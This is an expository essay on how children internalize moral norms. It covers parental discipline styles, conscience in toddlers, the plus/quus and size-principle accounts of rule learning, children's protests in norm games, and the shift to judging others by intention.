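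The children may have drawn a conclusion about themselves as well as about the robot. In 1973 Mark Lepper used the mild or severe threat to keep second-graders from playing with a toy. Three weeks later, he gave them a chance to win prizes by lying about their scores in a game. Those who had resisted the toy under the mild threat cheated less. Disliking one toy is unlikely to make a child honest about a score, but coming to think "I do what I'm supposed to" might. If that is right, the child has begun to hold a standard as her own, though that standard could be obedience to adults rather than fairness or care for anyone.

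### Hoffman and the child who made someone cry

A toy robot can't be hurt, but the psychologist Martin Hoffman based his theory on misdeeds with a victim, which matter most to morality. He divided discipline into three kinds. *Power assertion* covers threats, force, physical punishment and taking away privileges. *Love withdrawal* is showing anger or disappointment by turning away, refusing to speak or saying that one doesn't like the child. *Induction* is explaining how the child's behaviour affects someone else.

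Suppose the toddler has pushed a boy called Tom to get his truck. Her father says, "Look, Tom's crying. He's crying because you pushed him. Let's see if he's all right." On Hoffman's account, this works in stages.

1. The father's tone makes her stop and listen. Some pressure is useful here, because a child who is busy with a truck will ignore a mild remark.
2. His words direct her attention to Tom. Most children find another child's crying upsetting, a response that Hoffman calls *empathic distress*.
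3. He points out that she caused the crying. Her distress for Tom now includes blame for herself, and so becomes guilt.
4. He suggests something she can do about it. If she comforts Tom or gives back the truck, both of them may feel better.
5. After many such episodes, she remembers the pattern of pushing, crying, guilt and repair, but not the particular occasions on which her father explained it. The thought that pushing hurts people then seems to be her own.
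6. The next time she is about to push someone, the pattern comes to mind along with some of the guilt, and gives her a reason to stop.

Hoffman uses the fifth stage to explain how a parent's prohibition becomes the child's own. His explanation relies on the fact that people often remember what they learned but forget who told them. It also explains why too much pressure could prevent this change. A frightened toddler attends to her father and to what will happen to her, so she remembers the episode as being about his anger. If he is absent next time, the danger is gone. Love withdrawal has a similar weakness, since it makes her anxious about whether her father still loves her, and she thinks little about Tom.

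Hoffman's theory, like Blair's, is partly a theory of conditioning by other people's distress. But a child who was grabbing, shouting and pushing all at once can learn from an explanation which of these made someone cry. This partly answers Sedgwick's objection about theft, that conditioning gives a child no way to know which description of her act matters.

In 1967 Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein studied discipline among American seventh-graders, who were about twelve years old. Middle-class children whose mothers used more induction tended to show more guilt, admit their misdeeds and consider other people. Power assertion was associated with weaker moral development, and love withdrawal had little consistent relation to it. Fathers' discipline mattered less, and the pattern was mostly absent among working-class children, which is a problem for a theory about how children in general acquire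 a conscience. In 1996 Julia Krevans and John Gibbs tested whether empathy links induction to helpful behaviour. Children whose parents used more induction were more helpful, and the children's empathy largely accounted for the connection.

Children's own stories fit the theory less well. Lee (1965), in *Children's reactions to moral transgression*, asked 322 English children aged 9, 12 and 14 to finish stories in which someone does wrong. In the most common ending, somebody finds out and punishes the wrongdoer, whereas we might expect many endings with guilt and repair if induction were the main influence on the children. Lee took this as a sign of effective early conditioning, but a child can expect thieves in stories to get caught and still have another reason for not stealing. Among the older children, girls wrote more endings with confession, apology or repair than boys did, and Lee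 suggests that girls' social experience teaches them that such actions are appropriate.

If attention to victims helps people internalize norms, they should feel most committed to norms that protect someone. Deutchman and Yang (2026), in *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, asked 535 adults about norms of harm, fairness, generosity, purity and convention. They measured how far people wanted to follow each norm for its own sake, how important they thought it was, and how much their intentions depended on reputation. In general, norms against harm were the most internalized and conventions the least. Differences in how harmful people thought the behaviour was partly explained the differences in motivation.

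This fits Hoffman's theory but supports it only indirectly, since nobody asked the adults how their parents had brought them up. Deutchman and Yang also point out that people clearly internalize some conventions, such as saying "please" and "thank you". Forgetting to say "please" doesn't visibly hurt anyone, so induction can't explain all internalized norms. Bain's explanation, that years of disapproval leave an aversion, may work better for manners than for norms against harm.

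### Understanding the message and accepting it

Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued in 1994 that psychologists had paid too much attention to the parent's technique and too little to how the child interprets it. They divided internalization into two steps, in which the child must first perceive the parent's message accurately and then accept it.

Either step can fail. Lee reports that one child told the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, "Lies are bad because you get punished." The child's parents presumably wanted to teach something about honesty, but the child learned about punishment. Lee notes that even an adult's most cogent argument may seem irrelevant to a child. Parents can also mislead children by example. If they shout in proportion to the damage, a child may learn that breaking an expensive vase by accident is worse than breaking a cheap cup on purpose.

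Grusec and Goodnow suggest that the parent can help with the first step by being clear and consistent, using words that suit the child's age, and showing that the matter is important. A raised voice may help the toddler understand that pushing is more serious than spilling juice.

At the second step, the child is more likely to accept the message if the discipline seems fair and suited to the misdeed, if she cares about the parent or the victim, and if she feels that she has some choice. When parents threaten to take a twelve-year-old's phone unless she visits her grandmother, the threat may help her understand why they want her to go, but also make the message harder for her to accept.

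On this account, no technique is best for every occasion. Explaining a victim's feelings makes sense when a child has pushed someone, but not when a child is learning to hold a fork. A teenager who already knows that lying hurts people may find a lecture about it insulting. In Parke's experiment, the boys who heard that the toys might break had a better chance of understanding the rule, which is the first step, but his results don't show how many of them took the second step and accepted it.

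### Eager and grudging compliance

Grazyna Kochanska looked for signs of acceptance in toddlers too young to describe their reasons. In the 1990s, she and her colleagues watched mothers and their two- and three-year-olds in a room with a shelf of very attractive toys. The mothers told the children not to touch those toys and, at another point, asked them to tidy up after playing.

In *committed compliance*, the child takes over the task. She puts away one toy after another without reminders, or looks at the shelf, says "No touch" and turns away. In *situational compliance*, she cooperates only while her mother keeps prompting. She puts a block in the basket when her mother asks, then starts to play again. The child obeys in both cases, so someone who only counted the blocks in the basket might miss the difference.

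The mother then left, and the researchers watched whether the child left the forbidden toys alone or kept tidying. Children who had shown more committed compliance were more likely to keep to their mother's rules, but situational compliance did not predict this. Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001) followed children from 14 to 45 months and also found that only committed compliance was linked to behaviour when the child was alone. Children found it easier to leave toys on a shelf than to tidy up. Those who were eager about one kind of demand weren't reliably eager about the other, so committed compliance is not just a general tendency to behave well.

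The results support the idea that some toddlers already hold a parent's rule as their own. They could also reflect self-control, since a child with more of it can more easily leave a tempting shelf alone, whether or not her mother is there. Kochanska and her colleagues found that children with better self-control showed more committed compliance with the prohibition. But self-control can't easily explain the eagerness, because a child who struggles to restrain herself may not look pleased about it.

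Kochanska also found that the best discipline depends on the child's temperament. Fearful toddlers whose mothers used gentle discipline, with little force or threat, developed a stronger conscience and were better at keeping rules when alone, for example. Gentle discipline made no such difference among fearless toddlers. A secure and responsive relationship with their mother predicted conscience in them instead.

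This makes sense if discipline has to produce moderate discomfort, as Hoffman thought. A quiet reproach is enough to make a fearful child pay attention, but a fearless one may barely notice it. Harsher treatment is a poor solution because it tends to make her angry. But she may still keep the rule because she likes cooperating with her mother. If Kochanska is right, children who respond as weakly to warnings as the future offenders in Mauritius did may still acquire a conscience in a way that relies much less on fear.

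### Do the explanations cause the difference?

Most of the evidence about discipline at home is correlational, and parents and children affect each other. For example, a child who listens is easier to reason with. In 1986 Kathleen Anderson, Hugh Lytton and David Romney watched mothers of boys with serious behaviour problems and mothers of other boys. Each mother spent time with her own son, with another boy who had problems and with one who didn't. Both groups of mothers were more negative and demanding with the difficult boys, which suggests that the boys caused at least some of the harshness.

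Parents and children usually share genes, so a patient mother may both explain things patiently and pass on genes that make her daughter patient. Sara Jaffee and colleagues examined this possibility in 2004 by comparing identical and fraternal twins. Genetic differences between the children explained some of the variation in how much ordinary physical punishment they received, and most of the link between that punishment and antisocial behaviour. The same was not true of physical abuse, which seemed to make children more antisocial whatever their genes.

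These objections apply much less to the laboratory studies, where the experimenter decides which child hears what. They apply least to Aronson and Carlsmith, who gave both threats to the same children, so genes and temperament can't explain why a child liked the toy less after one threat than after the other. But a ten-minute experiment with a man and five toys is very different from years of discipline by a parent.

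Another objection is that an explanation may itself be a mild punishment. It is unpleasant for a child to hear his father say, "Tom's crying because you pushed him." In 1979 Carolyn Zahn-Waxler, Marian Radke-Yarrow and Robert King trained mothers of toddlers to record what happened when their children hurt someone or saw someone in distress. Toddlers whose mothers explained the harm with strong feeling were more likely to try to put things right, while calm explanations had little effect.

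For toddlers, then, reasons may work only with some emotional force behind them. *Disciplining young children* (1995), a review for paediatricians, similarly found that verbal explanations alone mostly fail to change young children's problem behaviour. Robert Larzelere and colleagues found in 1996 that toddlers went longest before repeating a misdeed when their mothers had combined reasoning with a punishment.

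Hoffman can accept all this, since he thought that induction needs some pressure to get the child's attention. It doesn't follow that the pressure explains the whole effect. In Parke's experiment, the boys heard the reason before they had done anything wrong, so it can't have been a punishment for touching the toys, and it still changed how they responded to the noise. Stopping a toddler this afternoon is also a different goal from getting her to keep the rule next year. Incentives that work in the short term can even make the long-term goal harder to reach. *The emergence of human prosociality* (Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt, 2014) describes experiments in which material rewards undermined young children's helping.

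Recent research has produced stronger evidence about the harm of physical punishment than about the benefit of reasons. In 2021 Anja Heilmann and colleagues reviewed 69 studies that followed children over time. Physical punishment consistently predicted worsening behaviour problems, including in studies designed to rule out other causes, and it did not predict improvement in any outcome. Difficult behaviour also led to more punishment, as Anderson and colleagues would expect, but this didn't explain away the effect of punishment on behaviour.

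A 2021 meta-analysis by Tracy Wong, Chiaki Konishi and Xiaoxue Kong combined results on how parenting styles relate to children's helping, sharing and comforting. Children did more of these if their parents were *authoritative*, which means warm and firm about rules, but also willing to give reasons for them. They did less if their parents were *authoritarian*, which means strict and demanding without much warmth or explanation. The associations were small. Because authoritative parents are warm as well as willing to explain, we can't tell from these correlations how much of the benefit comes from the reasons.

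## Learning a rule instead of a habit

An adult who gives a reason, such as "Tom's crying because you pushed him", tells a child what was wrong with her act. Many corrections come without a reason, and then the child has to work out for herself what to avoid.

Ada is three and has hit her little sister three times this week. Each time her mother caught her arm and said "No!" Ada could have learned any of these rules:

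- Do not hit her.
- Do not hit anyone.
- Do not hit when somebody is watching.

All of them fit what happened, and they lead to different behaviour only when Ada is, say, angry with a cousin or alone with her sister. A fourth scolding for the same thing wouldn't help her choose between them, and her mother couldn't tell from a peaceful week which one Ada had chosen. Developers who train language models have a similar problem, because two models can learn different values from the same data.

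### Plus and quus

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein described the general problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher trains a pupil to write out a series of numbers by adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. He has understood "add 2" as we would understand "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, and so on", and none of his earlier exercises conflicts with that. The teacher could give him a second rule for applying the first, but he could misunderstand that too. Wittgenstein thought that following a rule must ultimately rest on a shared practice, which people enter through training and examples.

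Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic says that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant *quus*:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have done fits both plus and quus, so you can't refute the sceptic by going back over your sums. Kripke had two objections to the reply that you meant plus because you were disposed to answer 125. First, people are also disposed to make mistakes, and someone who often forgets to carry the 1 still means addition. Second, what you meant by "plus" determines what you *ought* to say, while a disposition determines only what you *will* say.

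If Kripke was right, conditioning can't give anyone a rule just by producing dispositions. But his sceptic makes the same complaint about every adult, including one who learned arithmetic entirely from explanations. The puzzle therefore can't show that children who learn by reward and punishment are less able to follow rules than anybody else.

Without answering the sceptic, psychologists can still ask why nearly all children settle on plus. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, finds the start of an answer in the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. A learner who needed a rule for applying every rule would never get started. On Railton's reading of Hume, the mind extends a pattern to new cases by default, without consulting a rule, and corrects itself when its expectations fail. Wilfrid Sellars also thought that training could make a child's behaviour fit a rule before the child grasped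 it. Ada still needs a way to choose between "her" and "anyone", since both are natural ways to extend the pattern.

### The size principle

The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks children choose between rules by unconscious statistical reasoning. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) starts from a principle that also helps to explain how children learn words. If a child hears a new word three times, always for a Dalmatian, she has reason to think it means "Dalmatian" and not "dog". If it meant "dog", she would probably have heard it used for another breed too.

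The reasoning is *Bayesian*, which means that the learner starts with some view of how likely each rule is and adjusts it according to how well each rule predicted the evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence under the narrow rule ÷ chance under the wide rule)

Suppose Ada knows four ways to hit someone (slapping, punching, elbowing and swinging a toy) and three children she could hit (her sister, her cousin and a friend). "Do not hit your sister" then covers 4 acts, and "Do not hit anyone" covers 12. If each example is equally likely to be any of the acts that the true rule covers, a particular act against her sister, such as slapping her, has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/12 under the wide one. Each such example therefore triples the odds in favour of the narrow rule.

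| Examples so far, all involving her sister | Chance under the narrow rule | Chance under the wide rule | Odds for the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 3 to 1 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 1/144 | 9 to 1 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 1/1,728 | 27 to 1 |

If Ada thought both rules equally likely at the start, she should now be about 96% confident in the narrow one. This is an example of the *size principle*: other things being equal, the smallest rule that fits all the examples is the most probable, and each new example that fits it makes it more probable relative to the larger rules.

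May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the idea with dice. A friend has dice with between 6 and 10 sides, picks one at random, rolls it 12 times and never gets more than 5. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but they are about 459 times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

Ada would not always favour the narrow rule. If she had begun by thinking the wide rule 27 times as likely as the narrow one, perhaps because most rules she knows apply to everybody, she would now be undecided. A single scolding for hitting her cousin would also show her that "Do not hit your sister" isn't the whole rule.

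The calculation also depends on where the examples come from. Suppose Ada's sister is the only child she has the chance to hit. Her mother will then correct her only for hitting her sister, whichever rule is right, so the corrections are not evidence for the narrow rule. To use the size principle well, a child needs some idea of why she is seeing these examples and not others.

"Do not hit when somebody is watching" is the most awkward case. Ada's mother can't stop a blow that she doesn't see, so every correction on the spot fits this rule. If Ada treated her corrections as a random sample of forbidden acts, the size principle would favour it over "Do not hit anyone". If she realises that nobody can correct what nobody sees, the corrections give her no reason to prefer either rule. She could still learn the broader one if her sister told their mother afterwards, or if her mother gave a reason.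 "It hurts her" is true whether or not anybody is watching, which may help to explain why reasons matter so much for what children do when alone.

Ada treats "No!" as evidence about what is forbidden on Nichols's account, whereas on the prediction-error account it is a penalty that lowers the value of hitting. It could easily be both, so even a child who learned a norm entirely through scoldings could have come away with a rule as well as an aversion.

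### Causing harm and letting it happen

The size principle may also explain some finer features of moral rules, such as the distinction philosophers draw between doing and allowing. Most people think a rule against breaking promises forbids them to break their own but doesn't oblige them to stop others from breaking theirs. Acts that cause a bad outcome are a subset of the ways of causing or allowing it, so a child who hears only about people who caused it should infer the narrower rule.

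Adults learn invented rules in this way. *Learning social rules*, a 2016 blog post, describes experiments by Nichols and others in which participants saw examples of someone breaking a rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome. The participants extended the rule to other actions and outcomes of that form, but not to people who merely failed to prevent an outcome.

In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that one example was enough for people to favour an act-based rule, which forbids causing something. This is surprising if the size principle is the whole explanation, since one example in Ada's case gives odds of only 3 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have also learned an *overhypothesis*, a general belief about what rules are like. If you open several bags of marbles and find that each contains a single colour, you can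 infer the colour of the next bag from one marble. Similarly, someone who has learned many rules, most of them against causing something, will expect the next rule to be of that kind. The preference changes with the examples people see, which is easier to explain if they learned it than if it is fixed from birth.

Nichols explains the difference between intended harm and foreseen side effects in much the same way. In May's example, one child makes a classmate cry to create a diversion, while another sets off the fire alarm knowing that it will make a classmate cry. Harms that people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so a learner who has seen only intended harms should infer a rule against intended harms. Unlike Cushman's and Crockett's explanations, this one doesn't require harm as a means to have felt worse in the past. But the learner must already be able to tell what people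 intend. Heyes (2022), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, points out that Nichols's account assumes people inherit rich mental resources, including the concepts of agent, intention and cause.

Learners also need a policy for acts that nobody has mentioned. Nichols and Gaus describe two in *Unspoken Rules*. A learner can assume that an act is allowed unless someone has forbidden it, or that it is forbidden unless someone has allowed it. According to May, Nichols thinks that people can learn which to assume from how others teach them. A visitor who reads "No running, no diving" at a swimming pool will assume that she may float on her back. If a museum guide tells her which two exhibits she may touch, she will not touch the others.

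These are all simple rules, and children may know more. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, John Mikhail argues that even young children's moral competence resembles a legal code, with abstract theories of crime, contract and agency, and is much more complex than a list of commands like "share your toys". He thinks children can't learn all this from the evidence around them, so some of their moral knowledge must be innate. Nichols's results weaken that argument for rules like Ada's, but they don't show how a child would learn when self-defence excuses a blow, or how much risk to others is unreasonable. It is also easier to show that statistical reasoning *could* produce a rule than that children learn it that way.

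May also points out that many ordinary wrongs are failures to act, such as not repaying a debt or forgetting a birthday, so a theory of moral learning has to explain wide rules as well as narrow ones. Nichols can say that people learn wide rules from wider examples, but someone has to show that they get enough of those examples. Another problem May raises is that parents rarely explain the exceptions to a rule. May thinks that children learn about white lies partly by reinforcement, as they find that nobody punishes such lies and that being told one doesn't hurt much. If so, conditioning still has a role in learning rules, by teaching exceptions to a rule the child already has.

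### Learning what nobody taught, and feeling bound by it

So far, Ada has been finding out which rule the adults have in mind. Railton argues that moral learning can go further. He thinks people learn morality with the same general abilities they use to model the physical and social world, without needing an innate moral faculty.

Railton's clearest example of how much a learner can add to its experience comes from rats. After a rat has explored a maze, its brain reactivates the routes while it rests, and constructs short cuts that it has never taken and so has never been rewarded for. He thinks people explore their social world in a similar way, by simulating what will happen and how it will feel to everyone involved.

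Much of this learning comes from watching others and not from direct reward or punishment, so it isn't conditioning in the usual sense. It is also more than instruction, because a learner can form moral ideas that nobody taught her and end up rejecting her community's norms. Railton still keeps a central idea from learning theory, that people learn when things don't turn out as they expected. He disagrees with the conditioning theorist mostly about what such learning can produce.

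May describes a change that seems to fit Railton's view better than the size principle, because no authority had to give people new examples of a rule. American attitudes towards gay people improved quickly in many age groups and religious denominations. May thinks one large factor was that people already loved a daughter or a friend who then came out as gay, and they couldn't consistently accept that person's relationship while condemning others like it.

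Being asked for reasons may help children in a similar way. *The Development of Language and Morality as Forms of Social Action* (Li, 2022) reports an experiment in which children aged 4 to 5½ discussed with a puppet how to divide things between people. The children made fairer decisions when the puppet disagreed with them or asked them to justify themselves. Disagreement could work as a mild punishment, but a request for reasons is harder to explain that way, and it gives the child no answer to copy.

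None of this fully explains why a rule binds anyone. An anthropologist might work out from three scoldings that people in a village never step over a sleeping dog. She could be right, and almost certain, and still step over one when she was alone. Leo, too, knows the rule about lost property without being moved by it. Railton's partial answer is that someone who imagines another person's pain will usually want to prevent it. But that works only for norms that protect someone, and can't explain why a child would object to someone breaking the rules of a harmless game.

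### A puppet that plays the game wrongly

Children do object to this from an early age. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds with made-up games. In one game, an experimenter used a wooden bat to push a block into a gutter at the end of a board, and called this "daxing". She also tipped the board so that the block slid in, but treated that as a mistake. After the child had taken a turn, a puppet called Max announced that he was going to dax and tipped the board.

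In the control condition, the experimenter presented pushing and tipping as two things one could do, with no game. Max said he was going to show the child something and again tipped the board.

The three-year-olds often corrected Max when he got the game wrong, with remarks like "It does not go like this!", but rarely did so in the control condition. The two-year-olds made too few such remarks to show a clear difference. If commands such as "Take the stick!" are also counted as protest, children of both ages protested more in the game than in the control condition.

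A second experiment used the same game in both conditions. Another 24 three-year-olds first built with blocks and then learned a game in which the blocks had to go through holes in a wall. Max came in and started building. The children protested if he had said he was going to dax, but mostly left him alone if he had said he would rather build. Two-year-olds who learned a simpler game showed the same pattern, though they protested with commands rather than words about right and wrong.

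A pure conditioning account does not easily explain these results. The children had only just been introduced to daxing, so they had no history of reward or punishment for it. Max made the same movements with the same blocks in both conditions, so a dislike of the movements would have produced equal protest in both. The prediction-error rule also assigns value to the learner's own action. A child might avoid tipping the board because she expects trouble, but that doesn't explain why she tells Max not to.

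Some of the children who kept quiet may have noticed the mistake. Rakoczy and colleagues began with simple warm-up tasks in which Max forgot to use a tool he needed, and children who spoke up then were more likely to protest later (a correlation of 0.46). Some children, especially the two-year-olds, could therefore have understood the rules but been too shy to protest.

### One push of a snail shell

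Children will even infer a norm that doesn't exist. Schmidt and Rakoczy describe a 2016 experiment by Schmidt and other colleagues in which three-year-olds happened to see a stranger take junk out of a rubbish bag and use a piece of wood to push a damaged snail shell forward, for no obvious purpose. The children copied the action and protested when someone else later did something different with the junk, although nobody had taught them anything or rewarded anyone. They did not infer a norm if the stranger had marked the action as an accident.

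Schmidt and Rakoczy call this tendency *promiscuous normativity*. It would help a child learn the many customs of her group quickly, though she would also invent a few. The size principle alone doesn't account for it, because the narrowest conclusion that fits the evidence is that this stranger felt like pushing a snail shell that day, and the children inferred something about everyone. Perhaps they start with a strong expectation that whatever adults do on purpose is how people do things, just as Ayars and Nichols think that people expect rules to forbid acts.

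Children do notice when somebody presents a choice as a personal preference. Li also describes a study in which children aged three and a half helped to set up a tea party. Sometimes their partner said that at tea parties there, "we always use this kind of plate". At other times she said that she felt like using a certain cup. The children followed her choice more often when she presented it as a norm.

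### When an adult permits hitting

Suppose a teacher tells the class that today everyone may wear pyjamas and everyone may hit. Since the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues have asked children about both conventions, such as rules about clothing, and moral rules, which they define as rules about harm, rights and fairness. Blair later used this distinction to test psychopaths.

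According to Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, three- and four-year-olds typically say that hitting would be wrong even if there were no rule against it and adults allowed it, explaining that it hurts people. By contrast, preschool children think that people can change conventions and that conventions may differ from place to place.

Their behaviour shows a similar difference. In another study that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, three-year-olds helped decide the rule for a new game. They later enforced it only if everybody had agreed, and even a 90% majority wasn't enough. Children also criticise members of their own group more than outsiders for breaking the rules of a game, but they protest about harm whoever causes it.

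Children say hitting is wrong even when a teacher permits it. This seems to refute the idea that "wrong" just means "something I'd get punished for", since permission should then make hitting acceptable. A conditioning theorist can reply that permission doesn't erase the negative value a child has learned to attach to hitting. But parents scold children for breaking conventions too, and children do accept wearing pyjamas when the teacher allows it. The theorist then has to explain the difference by the victim's crying, which can keep the value of hitting low whatever the teacher says.

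That reply explains a good deal, but it requires abandoning the simple idea that children learn right and wrong from what adults punish. It also doesn't explain why children say the teacher would be mistaken about hitting, and not merely that they would hate to hit someone.

Nichols offers another explanation, that children use agreement as evidence. May compares this to a child in Australia who believes that July is a winter month until she sees films in which it is summer. It makes more sense for her to conclude that the season depends on where you are than that the films are wrong. Experiments in Ayars and Nichols's *Rational learners and metaethics* indicate that people reason about morality in this way. The more agreement they see about a moral claim, the more inclined they are to think it true for everyone. Near-universal agreement about unprovoked hitting would then make the rule seem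 universal. However, people can also agree about a convention. Driving on the right would still be a convention if everyone in the world did it.

### Do children copy their protests from adults?

Heyes thinks psychologists have read too much into early protest. On her account, young children comply with and enforce norms through general learning processes that many animals share, such as noticing how common an action is and what follows it. Explicit thinking about norms develops later, out of reasoning and talk with other people. Adults may not mean to teach any of this, but they "leak" their attitudes through casual remarks and displays of emotion. A child who has often heard "That's not how it goes" could pick up the phrase along with the disapproving tone.

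Heyes's best evidence is that people confuse what is common with what is right. After learning that members of a group listen to one kind of music, children between 4 and 13 disapprove of a member who listens to something else, and say things like "that's not allowed". She also cites studies in which the brain's reward system became active when people learned that others shared their judgment. If agreeing with others is itself rewarding, the children who watched the stranger push the snail shell may have copied him for that reward, which would fit a conditioning account.

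Copying plausibly explains the first daxing experiment, where the children had heard the experimenter call tipping the board a mistake, but it fits the second less well. In the second, the experimenter had built with the blocks herself, so the children had a model for building as well as for daxing. To protest at the right moment, they had to connect what Max was doing with what he had said he would do. A child may well have copied the words of her protest from adults, but she still has to know when to use them.

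Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children’s protest*, suggest three other reasons why a child might object to Max:

- He is disobeying the experimenter. When Brandl and colleagues repeated the daxing study, many children looked at the experimenter first, and stepped in after she had ignored them.
- He needs help. In a later study, a puppet tried to play correctly but couldn't because its hands were tied. Children offered more help, but they used words like "You must do it like this" just as often as they did with a puppet that simply broke the rule.
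- He said that he would dax and then did something else. Children might be correcting the mismatch between his words and his action.

The mismatch is a particular problem for the second daxing experiment, because the conditions differed only in Max's announcement. A child could protest for any of these reasons without thinking the game has rules Max must follow.

However, Brandl and colleagues themselves find none of these problems in some studies of moral norms. In one, three-year-olds and two puppets each made a drawing. When one puppet left, the other said it didn't like the absent puppet's drawing and tore it up. In the control condition, it tore up a blank sheet. Far more children protested when it tore up the drawing. No adult had introduced a rule, and the puppet did what it had announced and obviously needed no help. The children may have felt sorry for the absent puppet and had no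 rule in mind. If so, they were acting on the reason behind the norm, as Sam does. The evidence that young children treat norms as binding on others is therefore stronger for harm and property than for games, even though researchers designed the games to isolate the understanding of rules.

*Young children enforce social norms* argues that self-interest can't easily explain why children correct strangers, and that they do it because they identify with their group and want to preserve its ways. This would explain why they are stricter with their own group about the rules of games. It also suggests a motive for following harmless conventions, which neither the size principle nor empathy provides. That motive might still grow out of rewarding experiences of fitting in, so both this explanation and Heyes's could be right.

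### "Will" and "ought" in infancy

Babies can't protest in words, so researchers measure how long they look at something, on the assumption that they look longer at what they didn't expect. From around 15 months, infants look longer when someone divides things unequally between two recipients. In other studies, babies in their first year preferred a puppet that helped another puppet over one that got in its way. Dahl and Srinivasan note that researchers still disagree about whether that preference appears reliably.

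Even if it does, Schmidt and Rakoczy argue that we can't tell from looking times whether a baby thinks people *will* share equally or *ought* to. Before birth, a fetus that has got used to one sound will startle at a different one. Rochat and Agarwal (2023), in *Origins of Human Normativity*, see this ability to detect departures from a learned standard as the natural root of norms, and trace a path from there to the explicit rules of school-age children. They may be right about the root, but a fetus startled by a noise doesn't treat the noise as a mistake.

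By three, children can show the difference in whom they correct. In an experiment from 2009 that Schmidt and Rakoczy describe, one person sometimes said what another was doing and sometimes told the other what to do. Children corrected the speaker for a false description and the other person for not following an instruction. In both cases the words didn't match the action, so a child who noticed only the mismatch wouldn't know whom to correct. These children already distinguished between a statement that should fit the world and an instruction that people should carry out.

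### Chimpanzees, theft and fair pay

If general learning is enough to produce norms, we might expect to find them in other animals, which also learn from rewards and from one another. Chimpanzees sometimes break up fights in which they have no obvious stake. They also have local customs. One female who moved to a new group gave up her own method of cracking nuts and adopted the group's usual one.

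Schmidt and Rakoczy doubt that breaking up fights or the female's change of method shows an understanding of norms. The chimpanzees that break up fights are mainly high-ranking, and they benefit from a peaceful group and run little risk of retaliation. The female may have changed her method because the new one worked better, or because she copied whichever animals were dominant. In a controlled experiment, chimpanzees punished a thief that had taken their own food, but not one that had stolen from another chimpanzee.

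Early studies suggested that apes and monkeys also care about fairness, because they would refuse a piece of carrot if a companion got a grape for the same task. Later experiments suggested instead that chimpanzees refused because they were disappointed in the human who could have given them something better. Chimpanzees also look longer at films of adults killing infants than at films of hunting or nut-cracking but, as with babies, looking times don't clearly distinguish what they expect others will do from what they think others ought to do.

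Heyes, who agrees that norms are rare or absent in other animals, names the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Simon Fitzpatrick as dissenters from this sceptical reading. She also thinks that researchers have exaggerated the difference between humans and other animals in one respect. People readily pay to punish strangers' wrongdoing in laboratory games, but they seldom do so in ordinary life when nobody is watching. If bystanders who ignore a theft can still have norms, the chimpanzees' failure to punish thieves isn't strong evidence that they have none. A chimpanzee that does nothing may be indifferent to the theft or afraid of the thief, much as a three-year-old who says nothing to Max may just be shy.

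## How children come to judge others by intention

Most three-year-olds will protest if they see a puppet tear up someone's drawing on purpose. If the puppet had tripped and torn the drawing just as badly, most adults would think much better of the puppet. A child who agrees with them is judging the puppet partly by what it meant to do.

This matters for the argument about conditioning because punishment often tracks damage. A father who hears a crash and finds broken plates has to guess how they broke. If children learned right and wrong only from what adults scold, they might well conclude that the most damaging acts are the worst. A child who considers what the wrongdoer intended has picked up something that damage alone doesn't teach.

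### Fifteen cups and one cup

Piaget studied this in 1932 by telling children pairs of stories. In the best-known pair, a boy called John opens a door, not knowing there are cups behind it, and breaks fifteen. Another boy, Henry, breaks one cup while trying to take jam when his mother is out. Piaget asked which boy was naughtier. Most children under about ten chose John, who had meant no harm but had done more damage, while older children chose Henry.

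Piaget's explanation of the younger children's answers is close to a conditioning theory. *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013) describes his view that young children get their morality from authority. For them, the most obvious sign that an act is wrong is that somebody punishes it, and the most obvious cause of punishment is a bad outcome, so they learn to judge by outcomes. Piaget thought they start to judge by intention only later, when they work out rules with other children as equals, which requires them to see things from someone else's point of view.

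The story pair is a poor test of how much intention matters to a child. John broke fifteen times as many cups, so a child who gave intention some weight might still judge him naughtier. Henry was disobeying his mother, but he didn't mean to break anything either, so the stories don't compare deliberate damage with accidental damage.

Later researchers dealt with both problems by varying intention and outcome separately. One of Cushman and colleagues' stories, about a boy throwing a ball, shows how this works:

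| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Good intention | He aims at the toy box, and the ball lands in it | He aims at the toy box, but breaks his mother's mirror (*accidental harm*) |
| Bad intention | He aims at the mirror, but the ball lands in the toy box (*attempted harm*) | He aims at the mirror and breaks it |

Accidental harm and failed attempts to harm can help show whether someone judges by outcome or intention. Someone who judged only by outcome would condemn the accident and excuse the attempt, while someone who judged only by intention would do the reverse.

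### Naughtiness and punishment

Cushman and colleagues told one story of each informative kind to 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston. They checked that each child knew what the character had wanted and what had happened. Then they asked whether the character was "a bad, naughty boy" and whether he should be punished.

The order of the stories affected the answers, so children's answers to the first story they heard are the best guide to what they think without prompting. Older children were much less likely to condemn the accident (the correlation with age was −0.40). About 70% of children condemned the attempt, and age made no difference. So between four and eight, children mainly learn to excuse people who meant no harm, since they are already willing to blame people who meant harm and failed.

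Children also answered the two questions differently. These are their first answers to the first story, with all ages combined:

| | Naughty | Should be punished |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental harm | 34% | 53% |
| Attempted harm | 77% | 56% |

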